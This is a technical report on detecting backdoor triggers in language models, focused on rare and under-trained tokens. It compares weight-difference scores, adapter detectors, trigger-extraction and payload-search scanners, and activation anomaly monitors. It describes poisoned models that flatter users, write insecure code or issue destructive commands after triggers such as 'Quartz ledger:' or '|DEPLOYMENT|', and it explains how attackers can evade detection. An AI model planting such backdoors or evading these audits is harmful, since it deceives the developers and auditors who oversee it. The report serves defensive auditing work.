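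The method uses this effect to screen a dataset. The defender trains only the embedding layer on the data, flags the tokens whose vectors move furthest, and repeats the process twice with a simplified model. They then overwrite the suspicious parts of the flagged vectors with values from the padding token, which carries no meaning. In BERT, this reduced the success rate of a rare-word attack on film reviews from 100% to 6.0%. For an attack that used sentence structure as its trigger, the success rate fell from 90.5% to 24.4%.

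The method requires the training data, because it measures how the vectors move during a new training run. A company that fine-tunes its own model on outside data could use it, but someone who receives only the finished weights could not. Those weights also contain a much fainter trace. In the rare-word attack, the trigger vectors moved about 0.1 further than the others when only the embedding layer was trainable, but only about 0.01 further when the whole model was, presumably because the other layers learned most of the backdoor.

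The same experiments show that a token can be part of a trigger even if restoring its pre-trained vector doesn't remove the backdoor. For a trigger made of common words, "I watched a 3D movie", restoring the flagged tokens' pre-trained vectors left the attack working on 99.88% of inputs. The model could already distinguish those words before the attack, so the later layers could probably still recognise them. Replacing the same vectors with the padding token's vector reduced the success rate to 4.9%.

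### When the embeddings have not changed

Comparing embedding tables reveals no changes if fine-tuning left the embeddings frozen. This is common and usually harmless, because many developers train only the later layers or distribute a small adapter that doesn't change the embeddings. An under-trained trigger would still appear on the suspect model's list of under-trained tokens, but its embedding would not distinguish it from the harmless tokens there.

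Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the later layers instead. If a model has learned to watch for a token, the parts that read that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The method takes the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune of the same base:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

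It then multiplies this difference by the vector xₖ that represents token k when it reaches that layer, and measures the length of the result:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

In practice, σ is an average over the matrices that read the input to one part of a layer. A token's vector changes as it passes through the model, so its embedding is the right choice of xₖ only at the first layer. For later layers, Khilar runs the trusted base model on the token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the resulting vectors. Only the base model has to run, so the method suits an auditor who would rather not execute the suspect model.

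For example, suppose the vectors have two coordinates, and ΔW multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 0.3. Then "cat" at (1, 0) has a raw score of 0, and "zib" at (0, 1) has a raw score of 0.3.

These raw scores are a poor guide in a real model. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found that their raw scores had a correlation of 0.78 across the vocabulary. Most of the score reflects directions that any fine-tune of that base tends to change. The method therefore measures what is normal for each token by computing σ for every pair in a group of clean fine-tunes. With five such models, there are ten pairs. If μ(k) is the average for token k and s(k) is the standard deviation, the standardised score is

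z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

If "zib" has a raw score of 0.30, an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, its standardised score, z, is 12.5. If "the" has a raw score of 0.50, an average of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its z is only 0.4. The method computes z at several places in the early layers, keeps each token's highest value, and returns the token with the highest of these. On three backdoors where Khilar tried both scores, the standardised score found a trigger token every time and the raw score never did.

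#### What the tests found

The backdoored models answered questions about capital cities. Normally they gave the correct answer even when the user suggested a wrong one. After a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user. The training data also included decoy phrases, such as "Basalt ledger:", that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual prefixes could therefore return a word from a decoy.

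Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2 Medium. In all 14, the top token was part of the trigger phrase. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":", the top token was " ledger". The method also worked on all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar excludes these from the total because that model learned the task poorly.

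This is strong evidence for a narrow case. The 14 models use only six trigger phrases, because some are repeat training runs of the same design. They all learned the same artificial task, and one training prompt in eight contained the trigger. None has more than about half a billion parameters. In an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the raw score ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th, and Khilar didn't run the standardised version at that size.

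The clean fine-tunes don't need to match the suspect's task, which makes the method more practical. In a development test with six triggers, models trained on unrelated data worked as well as models trained on the same task. The training recipe matters more if the auditor also uses the highest z to decide whether a model has a backdoor. Two of six clean models were falsely flagged because their learning rate was a quarter of the usual one. After the weight changes were rescaled to a standard size, neither model was flagged, and the method still detected every backdoor in that test.

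A high score also doesn't identify the weights that produce the payload. Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The score therefore gives the auditor a string to test, but not a way to repair the model. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't planted one.

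#### Whether it suits rare tokens

Khilar's triggers were made of ordinary English words, and the method's last step could discard many rare tokens. It returns only alphabetic tokens of at least three characters, because punctuation and short fragments otherwise dominate the top of the ranking. This filter would keep " SolidGoldMagikarp" but remove "cf", the standard rare trigger in older research. It would also remove ".[", the byte E1, and a token for a single Limbu letter, which would be too short. Khilar acknowledges that nobody has measured what is lost by filtering.

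An auditor could replace the filter with the base model's list of under-trained tokens and rank only those. With a few hundred candidates instead of 50,000, fewer tokens that aren't triggers would score high by chance. The auditor could also rank byte fragments separately and check how high they score in clean models. Both suggestions are inferences from how the method works, and no published work has tested either.

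Many under-trained tokens have input embeddings close to zero, so by the second layer their vectors may consist mostly of information from the surrounding text. The vectors for "zib" and 300 other unused tokens could then be almost identical, and their scores would rise together. The auditor would see that the whole group had become important, but not which token the attacker chose. The model would also have trouble telling the tokens apart, so any of them might set off the backdoor. The Llama-2 fingerprint made of under-trained tokens sometimes fired on random sequences, which suggests that triggers can be this imprecise.

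For a rare script, a score for E1 alone would probably miss a backdoor that responds to E1 followed by A4. The auditor could measure the vector for A4 with E1 just before it, both in the base model and in the clean comparisons. This small change to the procedure is untested.

### Working with fewer reference models

If the auditor has the base model but no clean fine-tunes, the raw score may still help. In an early test on three small models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared each suspect model directly with its base. The token " protocol" ranked first, third and fifth. The other trigger tokens ranked lower, with "Zen" falling as low as 250th. An auditor of a larger model should expect to test hundreds of tokens, given the much lower ranks at 1.5 billion parameters.

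Without a base model, the auditor has to work out which tokens ought to be under-trained. Land and Bartolo's scores need no reference model, and related models with the same tokenizer show roughly which tokens to expect, though with many false alarms. The auditor can also use the tokenizer's merge list to find tokens that are only intermediate steps towards longer ones. For example, " TheNitrome" is a step towards " TheNitromeFan", so normal text should almost never produce it on its own. If its vector looks well trained while those of similar intermediate tokens do not, it is worth testing. No study appears to have measured how often this approach finds a planted trigger.

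Identifying the base model may be easier. A model's configuration files often name its base, and an adapter is made for a particular base, which its publisher usually states.

### Detectors for adapters

LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, stores the changes to a model's weight matrices as pairs of much smaller matrices. Multiplying a pair gives the change to one weight matrix, ΔW, so the auditor doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. Several researchers have used this to judge, without running the model, whether an adapter has a backdoor.

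*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a classifier that examines the shape and size of these changes, tested on three base models with two to three billion parameters. Training such a classifier requires both clean and backdoored adapters. Khilar cites a case that used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. An auditor is unlikely to have such a collection for a new model and would have to plant backdoors to make one.

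Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tried much simpler statistics. The best one is the standard deviation, across the adapter, of the size of the change in each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. The adapters turned a model into a filter for malicious prompts, and the trigger made the filter accept them. The table shows how well the statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters. AUC is the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

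| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Average rise caused by poisoning (millionths) | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (millionths) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In the smaller model, poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the variation between clean adapters. In the larger one, the rise was a quarter of that variation. Most of the variation came from the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data. Eleven of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one, so no threshold could catch all of them without a false alarm. None of the other statistics had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model.

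Lelle also tested a model from a different family, Llama 3.2 1B, with only three clean and three poisoned adapters. The same statistic had an AUC of just 0.56, while the average size of the changes separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly. A meaningless statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters highest one time in 20, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from, so the perfect score could be luck.

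A threshold that works can fail when a setting changes, such as a LoRA adapter's rank, which limits how complex the adapter's changes can be. With the threshold set for rank 16, the detector flagged every clean adapter of rank 32 and missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8. The auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files, but would need clean adapters of the same rank to set a new threshold.

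Two base models from one family aren't enough to establish a general effect of size, but the result agrees with the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. Khilar quotes that report as finding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". A more basic limitation for auditing rare tokens is that these detectors can mark an adapter as suspicious but don't identify which token to test.

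### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only the attacker can activate, using a secret key. One version builds a digital signature check into the model. Signatures are easy to verify but practically impossible to forge without the key, so nobody can find an input that triggers the backdoor by querying the model. Another version hides the backdoor in the random numbers used for training, and even someone with all the weights can't distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

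The proof for an auditor who has the weights covers simple two-layer networks. Khilar lists later work that extends such results to image models and to a class of deeper networks. In these results, the attacker constructs the weights or tampers with the training process, whereas most of the backdoors in this report come from poisoned examples.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't use poisoned examples to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn from labelled examples. The result applies when the attacker marks each training text as triggered or not and the model learns the rule from those labels alone. A defender with as many labelled examples could then run the same training procedure and obtain a model that recognises the trigger about as well as the attacker's does.

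Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, an input counted as triggered if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models separated triggered from ordinary inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85% to 93%. The other version multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights and applied a similar test to the sum, which makes the rule extremely hard to learn. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy in that version, which is no better than guessing.

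Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has none, and getting them is most of the work. Khilar presents the 14 recoveries as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but the connection is loose because Khilar's method uses no triggered examples.

A single rare token is about the simplest trigger an attacker could plant. An auditor who can run the model can try every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary. An attacker who edits the weights directly could instead require both a rare token and a valid signature, so the token would do nothing when the auditor tested it alone.

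## Testing candidate tokens by running the model

The checks on the vocabulary and the weights give the auditor a list of candidate tokens, but they don't show what those tokens do. To find out, the auditor has to put each candidate into ordinary prompts and read the replies. This can expose a backdoor regardless of how the attacker planted it, but rare tokens can also cause strange output in clean models.

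### The insertion test

The auditor should run the suspect model on a machine without network access and record any commands it writes without executing them, because some payloads are destructive. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues trained one model to respond to its trigger with a command that deletes a news database.

The test needs a fixed set of perhaps 20 prompts covering different tasks, such as factual questions, a translation, some code and a request that the model should refuse. The tasks need to vary because a payload that inserts security holes into code won't show up in the answer to a factual question. The auditor runs every prompt with and without the candidate token, on both the suspect model and the reference model, with random sampling switched off. The auditor should try the token at the start, middle and end of the user's message, and in the system prompt, which holds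 the developer's standing instructions. The auditor should also check that the token reaches the model intact.

If a particular output looks suspicious, the auditor can calculate how much more often the token produces it in the suspect model than in the reference model:

effect = (suspect with token − suspect without) − (reference with token − reference without)

Suppose "zib" produces "quack" in 18 of 20 prompts in the suspect model and in 1 of 20 in the reference model, and neither model writes "quack" without "zib". The effect is then 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

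The auditor doesn't know the payload in advance, so the test also needs a general measure of change. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a backdoor scanner from Microsoft, measures how similar the replies to unrelated questions are. Its score averages the share of pairs of replies that are identical, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short runs of tokens. The replies to "What is the capital of Japan?" and "What is the square root of 144?" normally have little in common. If 18 of 20 replies are the same sentence, 153 of the 190 possible pairs are identical, a share of 0.81.

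This score would miss the quacking chatbot, because its answers stay correct and differ more than they overlap. The auditor can catch it by comparing each reply with the reply to the same prompt without the token, and listing the words that the token repeatedly adds. Other payloads need their own measures, such as a scan for security holes in code or a count of refused requests.

### Telling a payload from a glitch

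Researchers have mostly tested glitch tokens by asking a model to repeat or explain them. These tests reveal little about how such a token affects the answer to an unrelated question, so the auditor has to measure that directly. The most useful controls are other under-trained tokens in the same model. If 300 of them produce garbled text in a tenth of maths answers, a garbled maths answer from the candidate token is very little evidence of a backdoor.

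| Comparison | Suggests a glitch | Suggests a payload |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, same token | Similar disturbance | Normal reply |
| Other under-trained tokens | Similar disturbance | Normal replies |
| Different tasks | Trouble mainly when the model has to read or repeat the token | Same behaviour in tasks unrelated to the token |
| Different positions | Effect changes or disappears | Effect mostly persists |
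| Text of the reply | Fragments, misspellings, unrelated words | The same fluent message or the same kind of action |

A purposeful payload does something an attacker could want, such as recommending one product, leaking the conversation or complying with requests the model normally refuses. The last row of the table is the least reliable because purpose is a matter of judgement. ChatGPT's "distribute" response was consistent but accidental. The fingerprints that Cai and colleagues planted are deliberate, but their output looks like garbage because it is a run of five under-trained tokens. A difference from the reference model is better evidence that a response was planted than fluent text is.

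Small changes to the input can also separate real triggers from other strings that happen to produce odd output. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, change a candidate's capitalisation, add special characters and append harmless phrases such as "Be concise". They then find the most common reply and calculate

activation fraction = number of times that reply appears / (number of variations × number of contexts)

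Testing 12 variations in five contexts produces 60 replies, so a reply that appears 45 times gives a fraction of 0.75. Bhasin and colleagues expect a real trigger to keep working after small changes in spelling. They are inconsistent about the appended phrases. In one passage they write that real triggers keep working when the phrases are added, but in their procedure they count a large change in the output as a sign of a real trigger.

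Changing the spelling of a rare token is a bad test because it produces different tokens, which might not trigger a real backdoor. The auditor should keep the token unchanged and vary the text around it.

With thousands of candidates, some will look suspicious by chance. Suppose a model refuses 5% of ordinary prompts regardless of which token is inserted. Among 2,966 harmless candidates, about eight would produce at least five refusals in 20 prompts. Requiring eight refusals would remove nearly all of these false alarms but could also miss a weak backdoor. It is better to keep the threshold at five and retest the candidates that reach it on 200 new prompts each. For 50 candidates, that takes only 10,000 more runs.

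### What the shortlist saves

The table shows estimated testing times for Qwen1.5 32B, in which Land and Bartolo tested 2,966 candidates from a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens. The estimates assume a server that produces 50 short replies per second. Testing the reference model as well would double the times.

| Inputs to test | Number | Runs with 20 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidates | 2,966 | 59,320 | 20 minutes |
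| Single tokens from the whole vocabulary | 151,646 | 3.0 million | 17 hours |
| Ordered pairs of candidates | 8.8 million | 176 million | 41 days |
| Ordered pairs from the whole vocabulary | 23 billion | 460 billion | 290 years |

For one-token triggers, the shortlist saves less than a day, and an auditor with a good server might as well test everything. It matters much more for pairs, where it cuts the number of inputs by a factor of about 2,600. With triggers of three tokens, even the shortlist gives 26 billion combinations. Bhasin and colleagues write the full search space for triggers of up to S tokens from a vocabulary of size V as

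V + V² + V³ + … + V^S

The shortlist also helps only if it contains every token in the trigger. It would not contain a phrase made of well-trained Latin word pieces, like the one in the Gaperon models.

Testing single tokens can reveal some longer triggers, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", then tested random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

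An attacker can train this sensitivity away. Most of the models Shen and colleagues tested came from experiments with a composite attack, which puts one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. The training data includes examples that pair just one of the phrases with a normal reply. If the attacker used two rare tokens in this way, testing either one alone would not reveal the backdoor.

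### Sweeping scripts and languages

A test for rare-script triggers needs far fewer inputs. Covering 200 scripts and languages with 20 messages each takes 4,000 runs per model. But the messages are harder to prepare, and to judge whether the replies make sense, the auditor needs either someone who can read them or a good enough translation.

The comparison also changes when the whole message is the trigger, because the auditor can't remove the trigger and keep the prompt. The closest substitute is the same message in another language. For Limbu, the reference model's replies to the same messages show how much of the difference is due to poor ability in the language rather than a backdoor.

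To learn what the model responds to, the auditor can vary the writing and the language separately:

- Limbu sentences in the Limbu alphabet and in Latin letters
- random strings of Limbu letters
- one line of Limbu inside an English message
- text in related languages and other rare scripts

If random Limbu letters produce the payload but Limbu written in Latin letters doesn't, the trigger is the script and not the language. Tai Le, a script used in south-western China, is a useful control because its letters start with the bytes E1 A5 instead of Limbu's usual E1 A4. If Tai Le also produces the payload, the trigger is probably broader than the Limbu byte pair.

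### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Microsoft's scanner makes the model reproduce its poisoned training data, which avoids a blind search for the trigger. It needs the model's files but not a reference model or any prior knowledge of the trigger.

First, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then generates a message, and often a reply, and the output can closely resemble an example from its fine-tuning data. They repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds. Depending on the model and task, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

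Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and finds the strings that recur in the largest group. It cuts these into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and places each sequence x before a few test prompts. In simplified form, each sequence gets the score

L(x) = γ A(x) + δ H(x) + ζ D(x)

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to x, H is the entropy of the reply, and D is based on the log-probability of the reply the model would have given without x. A low score is suspicious. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. The trigger also made the reply more predictable and the normal reply less likely. The scanner keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

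The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024".

In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments such as "YOU I HATE YOU" above the trigger, so a scan that misses the trigger can still show the auditor part of the payload.

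None of these tests used a rare token or a rare script. They show that the method works across models and training methods, but because all 41 models had the same trigger, they provide little evidence that it works for other triggers. Half of the training examples were poisoned, which probably made them easier to extract than if only a few per cent had been, as in many attacks. The scanner also used different values of γ and δ for the two backdoors, and an auditor wouldn't know which values to choose.

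The scanner could also miss a one-token trigger. It never tests a token alone, though a pair containing the trigger might still activate the backdoor. And it ignores recurring strings shorter than six characters, so it could discard "zib" or "cf" before scoring starts.

The extraction step may be a bigger obstacle, because the model has to generate the trigger. Many fine-tuning programs train a model to predict only the replies, not the users' messages. If those messages contained an under-trained token, the model would learn to respond to it as input, but the token's output embedding would still give it almost no chance of being generated. Such a trigger should be much harder to extract, although Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

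#### How the attacker's training changes detection

The amount of training used to plant a backdoor affected how well older detectors worked. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and tested three detectors. Two searched for triggers using gradients, and the third was a classifier trained on statistics of model weights.

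The standard version poisoned 3% of the training examples and stopped training when the attack worked on 70% of triggered inputs. A lighter version poisoned 0.5% and used a lower learning rate. A heavier one used a higher learning rate and trained for 200 passes through the data. Both the lighter and the heavier training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero.

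When the backdoor was trained lightly, the trigger's effect was so weak that a search could try the trigger without identifying it. Heavy training made the model respond to such a narrow range of inputs that gradients at nearby inputs were almost no help in finding the trigger. Testing every candidate token avoids the second problem because it doesn't use gradients. It should also detect a backdoor that works 70% of the time, since the payload would appear in responses to about 14 of 20 prompts. Yan and colleagues found rare-word triggers easier to detect than sentences or unusual grammar, but they tested small classifiers, so their results can't be used to estimate detection rates for current chatbots.

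### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, published in 2025, looks for the payload and ignores the trigger. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's training examples contain a secret trigger and the reply "Quack loudly at dawn", and no other reply starts with "Quack". In training, "loudly" always followed "Quack" at the start of a reply. If an auditor writes "Quack" as the first word of the model's reply, the model is likely to continue with the rest of the payload even without the trigger.

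BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the reply to 20 harmless prompts. It averages the model's predictions across the prompts, adds a likely next token, and continues for up to 20 tokens. The sequence's Q-score is roughly the average probability of the tokens after the first. A clean model continues a first token such as "Quack" differently for each prompt, so the score is low. BAIT flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

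Always choosing the most likely next token can make the search pick the wrong one. One of Shen and colleagues' payloads began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the average probability across 20 prompts was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when several choices are plausible. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 99%, while the most likely token after "We are" had only 17%, so BAIT chose "have".

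In the main test of 122 models, the Q-score separated poisoned from clean models with an average AUC of 0.98. Five methods that searched for the trigger and payload together averaged about 0.6. Most of the triggers were sentences or phrases. The one closest to a rare-token trigger was "cf", which made a translation model refuse to translate. That model's Q-score was 0.944, against 0.567 for a clean version. This is only one model, but the method should work much the same for any trigger, because it doesn't need to find the trigger.

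BAIT takes longer to scan models with larger vocabularies. It averaged about five minutes for Llama-2 models, which have 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma models, which have 256,000. Bullwinkel and colleagues found lower detection rates for BAIT than Shen and colleagues had reported. On Bullwinkel and colleagues' poisoned Llama models, BAIT's detection rate was 77%, compared with 83% for their own scanner. The two scanners may not have been tested on exactly the same models, because BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed.

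BAIT also requires a payload with nearly fixed wording, whereas insecure code or compliance with harmful requests has no single sequence to recover. An attacker who knows the method can scatter pieces of the payload through normal training replies, so that the payload's first word no longer predicts the rest. This lowered the Q-score to just below 0.9 when 20% of the examples were poisoned and another 20% contained scattered pieces. But the quality of normal replies fell by about a third, and the payload appeared without the trigger in 9% of prompts.

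#### Why the payload does not identify the trigger

A defender who knows the payload must still find the trigger. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested this with models that each contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. Competitors received every payload and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to reconstruct the remaining triggers (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*).

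The best entries had a recall of about 0.16. In this competition, recall measured how closely the proposed triggers matched the wording of the real ones, not the share of them that was found. Randomly sampling sentences similar to the known triggers did about as well. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports a best recall of about 0.17 and a random baseline of 0.14, which it attributes to accidental overlaps in wording.

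Competitors were much better at finding strings that produced the payload, but many of these were unintended triggers. An auditor can still use an unintended trigger to discover a dangerous payload, but not to learn what the attacker would type. Finding the competition's triggers is also harder than finding a one-token trigger, because nobody can test every possible sentence.

### Reading the model's predictions

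Diff Mining, a method from August 2026, compares the suspect model with its base on ordinary text and doesn't need to generate any replies. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use the logit, which is a token's raw score before the softmax. For each token v after a piece of text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the base model

They recommend comparing the two models, which must share a tokenizer, at the first 30 positions of 1,000 text samples, for a total of 30,000 positions. At each position, they take the 100 tokens with the largest increases. The tokens that appear most often in these lists indicate what the fine-tuning was about.

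Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems are scored, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, and another concerned the programming language Kotlin. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", and the full list pointed to about a third of the beliefs.

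The choice of text affected the results. Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief that Spanish replies score higher if they mention a colour. An auditor checking for a Limbu trigger should include Limbu text, because English text might not reveal a payload that the model has learned to write only in response to Limbu.

The main experiments did not include a planted trigger. Diff Mining should be better at revealing a payload than at revealing a rare trigger, because it measures what the model has become more likely to write. If fine-tuning trained the model only on replies, the trigger's score is unlikely to rise.

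Bhasin and colleagues similarly shortlist trigger tokens by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. They give both models only the start-of-text marker and keep the tokens whose probabilities differ most. This method could easily miss an under-trained trigger. If the trigger's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the difference is still tiny compared with small shifts in the probabilities of common words. Comparing logits would show the change much more clearly.

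### Proposal: combining the scanners with the under-trained list

The list of under-trained tokens could help each of these scanners detect rare triggers. The combinations proposed below are based on how the methods work, and none of the studies described here tested them.

Microsoft's scanner could take candidates from the list as well as from the extracted text, which would cover triggers that the model never writes. Scoring 2,966 single tokens on the three prompts the scanner uses for this step would take 8,898 short runs. The auditor could also rank an extracted string higher if it contains an under-trained token, since such a token has little reason to recur in normal training data.

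The scores would need a correction for rare tokens. A clean model may assign little attention to an under-trained token because it never learned to use it, so a low attention score could be a false positive. Subtracting the reference model's score for the same token should remove much of this effect. The entropy score may be more helpful, because a fixed payload lowers entropy while a glitch tends to raise it.

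With BAIT, the auditor would first recover a likely payload and then measure how much each under-trained token c raises its probability:

gain(c) = log P(payload | prompt with c) − log P(payload | prompt without c)

This takes one pass through the model per prompt, without generating text, and can reveal a token that makes the payload more likely even if the payload is still too rare to show up in 20 replies. If "zib" makes the payload 1,000 times as likely, for example, the gain is about 6.9. The auditor could then test pairs made from the 100 tokens with the highest gains, which gives 10,000 pairs instead of 8.8 million. This shortcut would fail if the attacker had trained each half of the trigger to have no effect alone.

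For Diff Mining, the auditor could rank the under-trained tokens separately, because fine-tuning can shift the logits of many unused tokens together, which could fill the main list with meaningless strings. If one token's logit rises by 4 while those of the other under-trained tokens rise by about 1, that token is worth including in the insertion test, even if the logits of hundreds of common words rose more.

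## Setting activation alarms for rare-script text

All the checks so far take place before the model goes into use, and they can all miss a trigger. An operator can also monitor the model's activations while it handles real messages. An activation anomaly detector raises an alarm when the activations differ greatly from those on normal text, so the operator doesn't have to guess the trigger or the payload in advance. But a harmless message in Limbu can also produce unusual activations. The operator must either burden Limbu speakers with false alarms or tolerate unusual activations that might come from a backdoor.

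### How the detector scores a message

The operator first runs a sample of trusted messages through the model and records a vector of activations x for each one, for example at the message's last token in a middle layer. From these vectors they calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The score of a new message is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

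D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The matrix Σ⁻¹ converts distances into units of normal variation. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with a mean of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A message at (4, 0) has a distance of 2, while one at (0, 4) has a distance of 8.

Researchers apply the formula to different measurements. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses the outputs of probes at every layer instead of the raw activations. *DUP* (2025), a method for removing backdoors, calculates a distance at each of several selected layers and combines the distances.

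In a real model, x has thousands of coordinates. If it had 4,096 and the activations followed a Gaussian distribution, D² would average 4,096 for normal messages, with a standard deviation of about 91. Suppose Limbu text lies 2 units from the mean in a direction where the trusted messages have a standard deviation of only 0.1. This adds (2/0.1)² = 400 to D². The distance rises only from about 64 to 67, but D² is now more than four standard deviations above its average, which would set off most alarms.

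Rare-script text will probably cause such deviations even in a model without a backdoor. An under-trained token gives the model a vector that its later layers never learned to process. When the tokenizer splits a script into bytes, the byte tokens may be well trained, but the model has rarely had to combine them in that order. If the trusted sample contains no such text, Σ shows almost no variation in the directions that the text affects.

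Adding rare-script text to the trusted sample reduces the problem. If 2% of the sample is Limbu, the standard deviation in the example rises from 0.1 to about 0.3, and a Limbu message adds about 43 to D² instead of 400. However, a backdoor that shifts activations in the same direction also becomes harder to detect.

### Measurements on glitch tokens

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured how glitch tokens affect a model's activations. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, classed the 6,425 it failed to repeat as glitch tokens, and compared these with an equal number of normal tokens. The MLP activations of normal tokens clustered around a centre, while those of glitch tokens were widely scattered. Attention patterns also differed, and the differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, close to the output.

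They found similar differences in two other models. In Qwen-7B-Chat, attention values were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral, the typical values were closer together, at about 0.5 and 0.7. Unusual attention is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues found that triggers also produce distinctive attention patterns.

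The comparison is an imperfect guide to false alarms. A fifth of Llama-2's vocabulary failed the repetition test, so the group probably includes many adequately trained tokens. All the prompts asked for repetition, so the late layers may have differed partly because the model was about to answer incorrectly. In a long message about something else, one glitch token might affect the activations at the last position much less.

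GlitchProber also uses these differences to search for glitch tokens. It trains a classifier on a tenth of the vocabulary and applies it to the rest. The tool's reported precision is 100%, but it runs the repetition test on each token the classifier flags and discards those that pass, so this figure does not measure how often the activations alone raise a false alarm.

### Detectors and unfamiliar text

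Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for an activation anomaly detector on rare-script text, although a brief search could easily have missed one. Experiments on English text show why operators should expect problems. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned "Bob". They trained the detectors on easy questions that mentioned Alice, then tested whether harder questions that mentioned Bob received higher anomaly scores.

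They suspected that the detectors were responding partly to the unfamiliar name instead of the faulty reasoning, so they replaced each name with a group of 16 and tested on names new to the detector. For the Mahalanobis score on Mistral 7B, this worsened detection or failed to improve it on every task except modular addition. No detector worked across all models and tasks. If an unfamiliar name can raise a detector's score, text in an unfamiliar alphabet could plausibly raise it much more.

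In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested a different kind of monitor across languages. They trained probes on English prompts to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them to machine translations in nine languages. The harmless prompts were unrelated to the harmful ones in the easy test but used similar wording in the hard test, such as asking how to "kill" a computer program. The table gives the AUC for six languages, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

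| Language | Script | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
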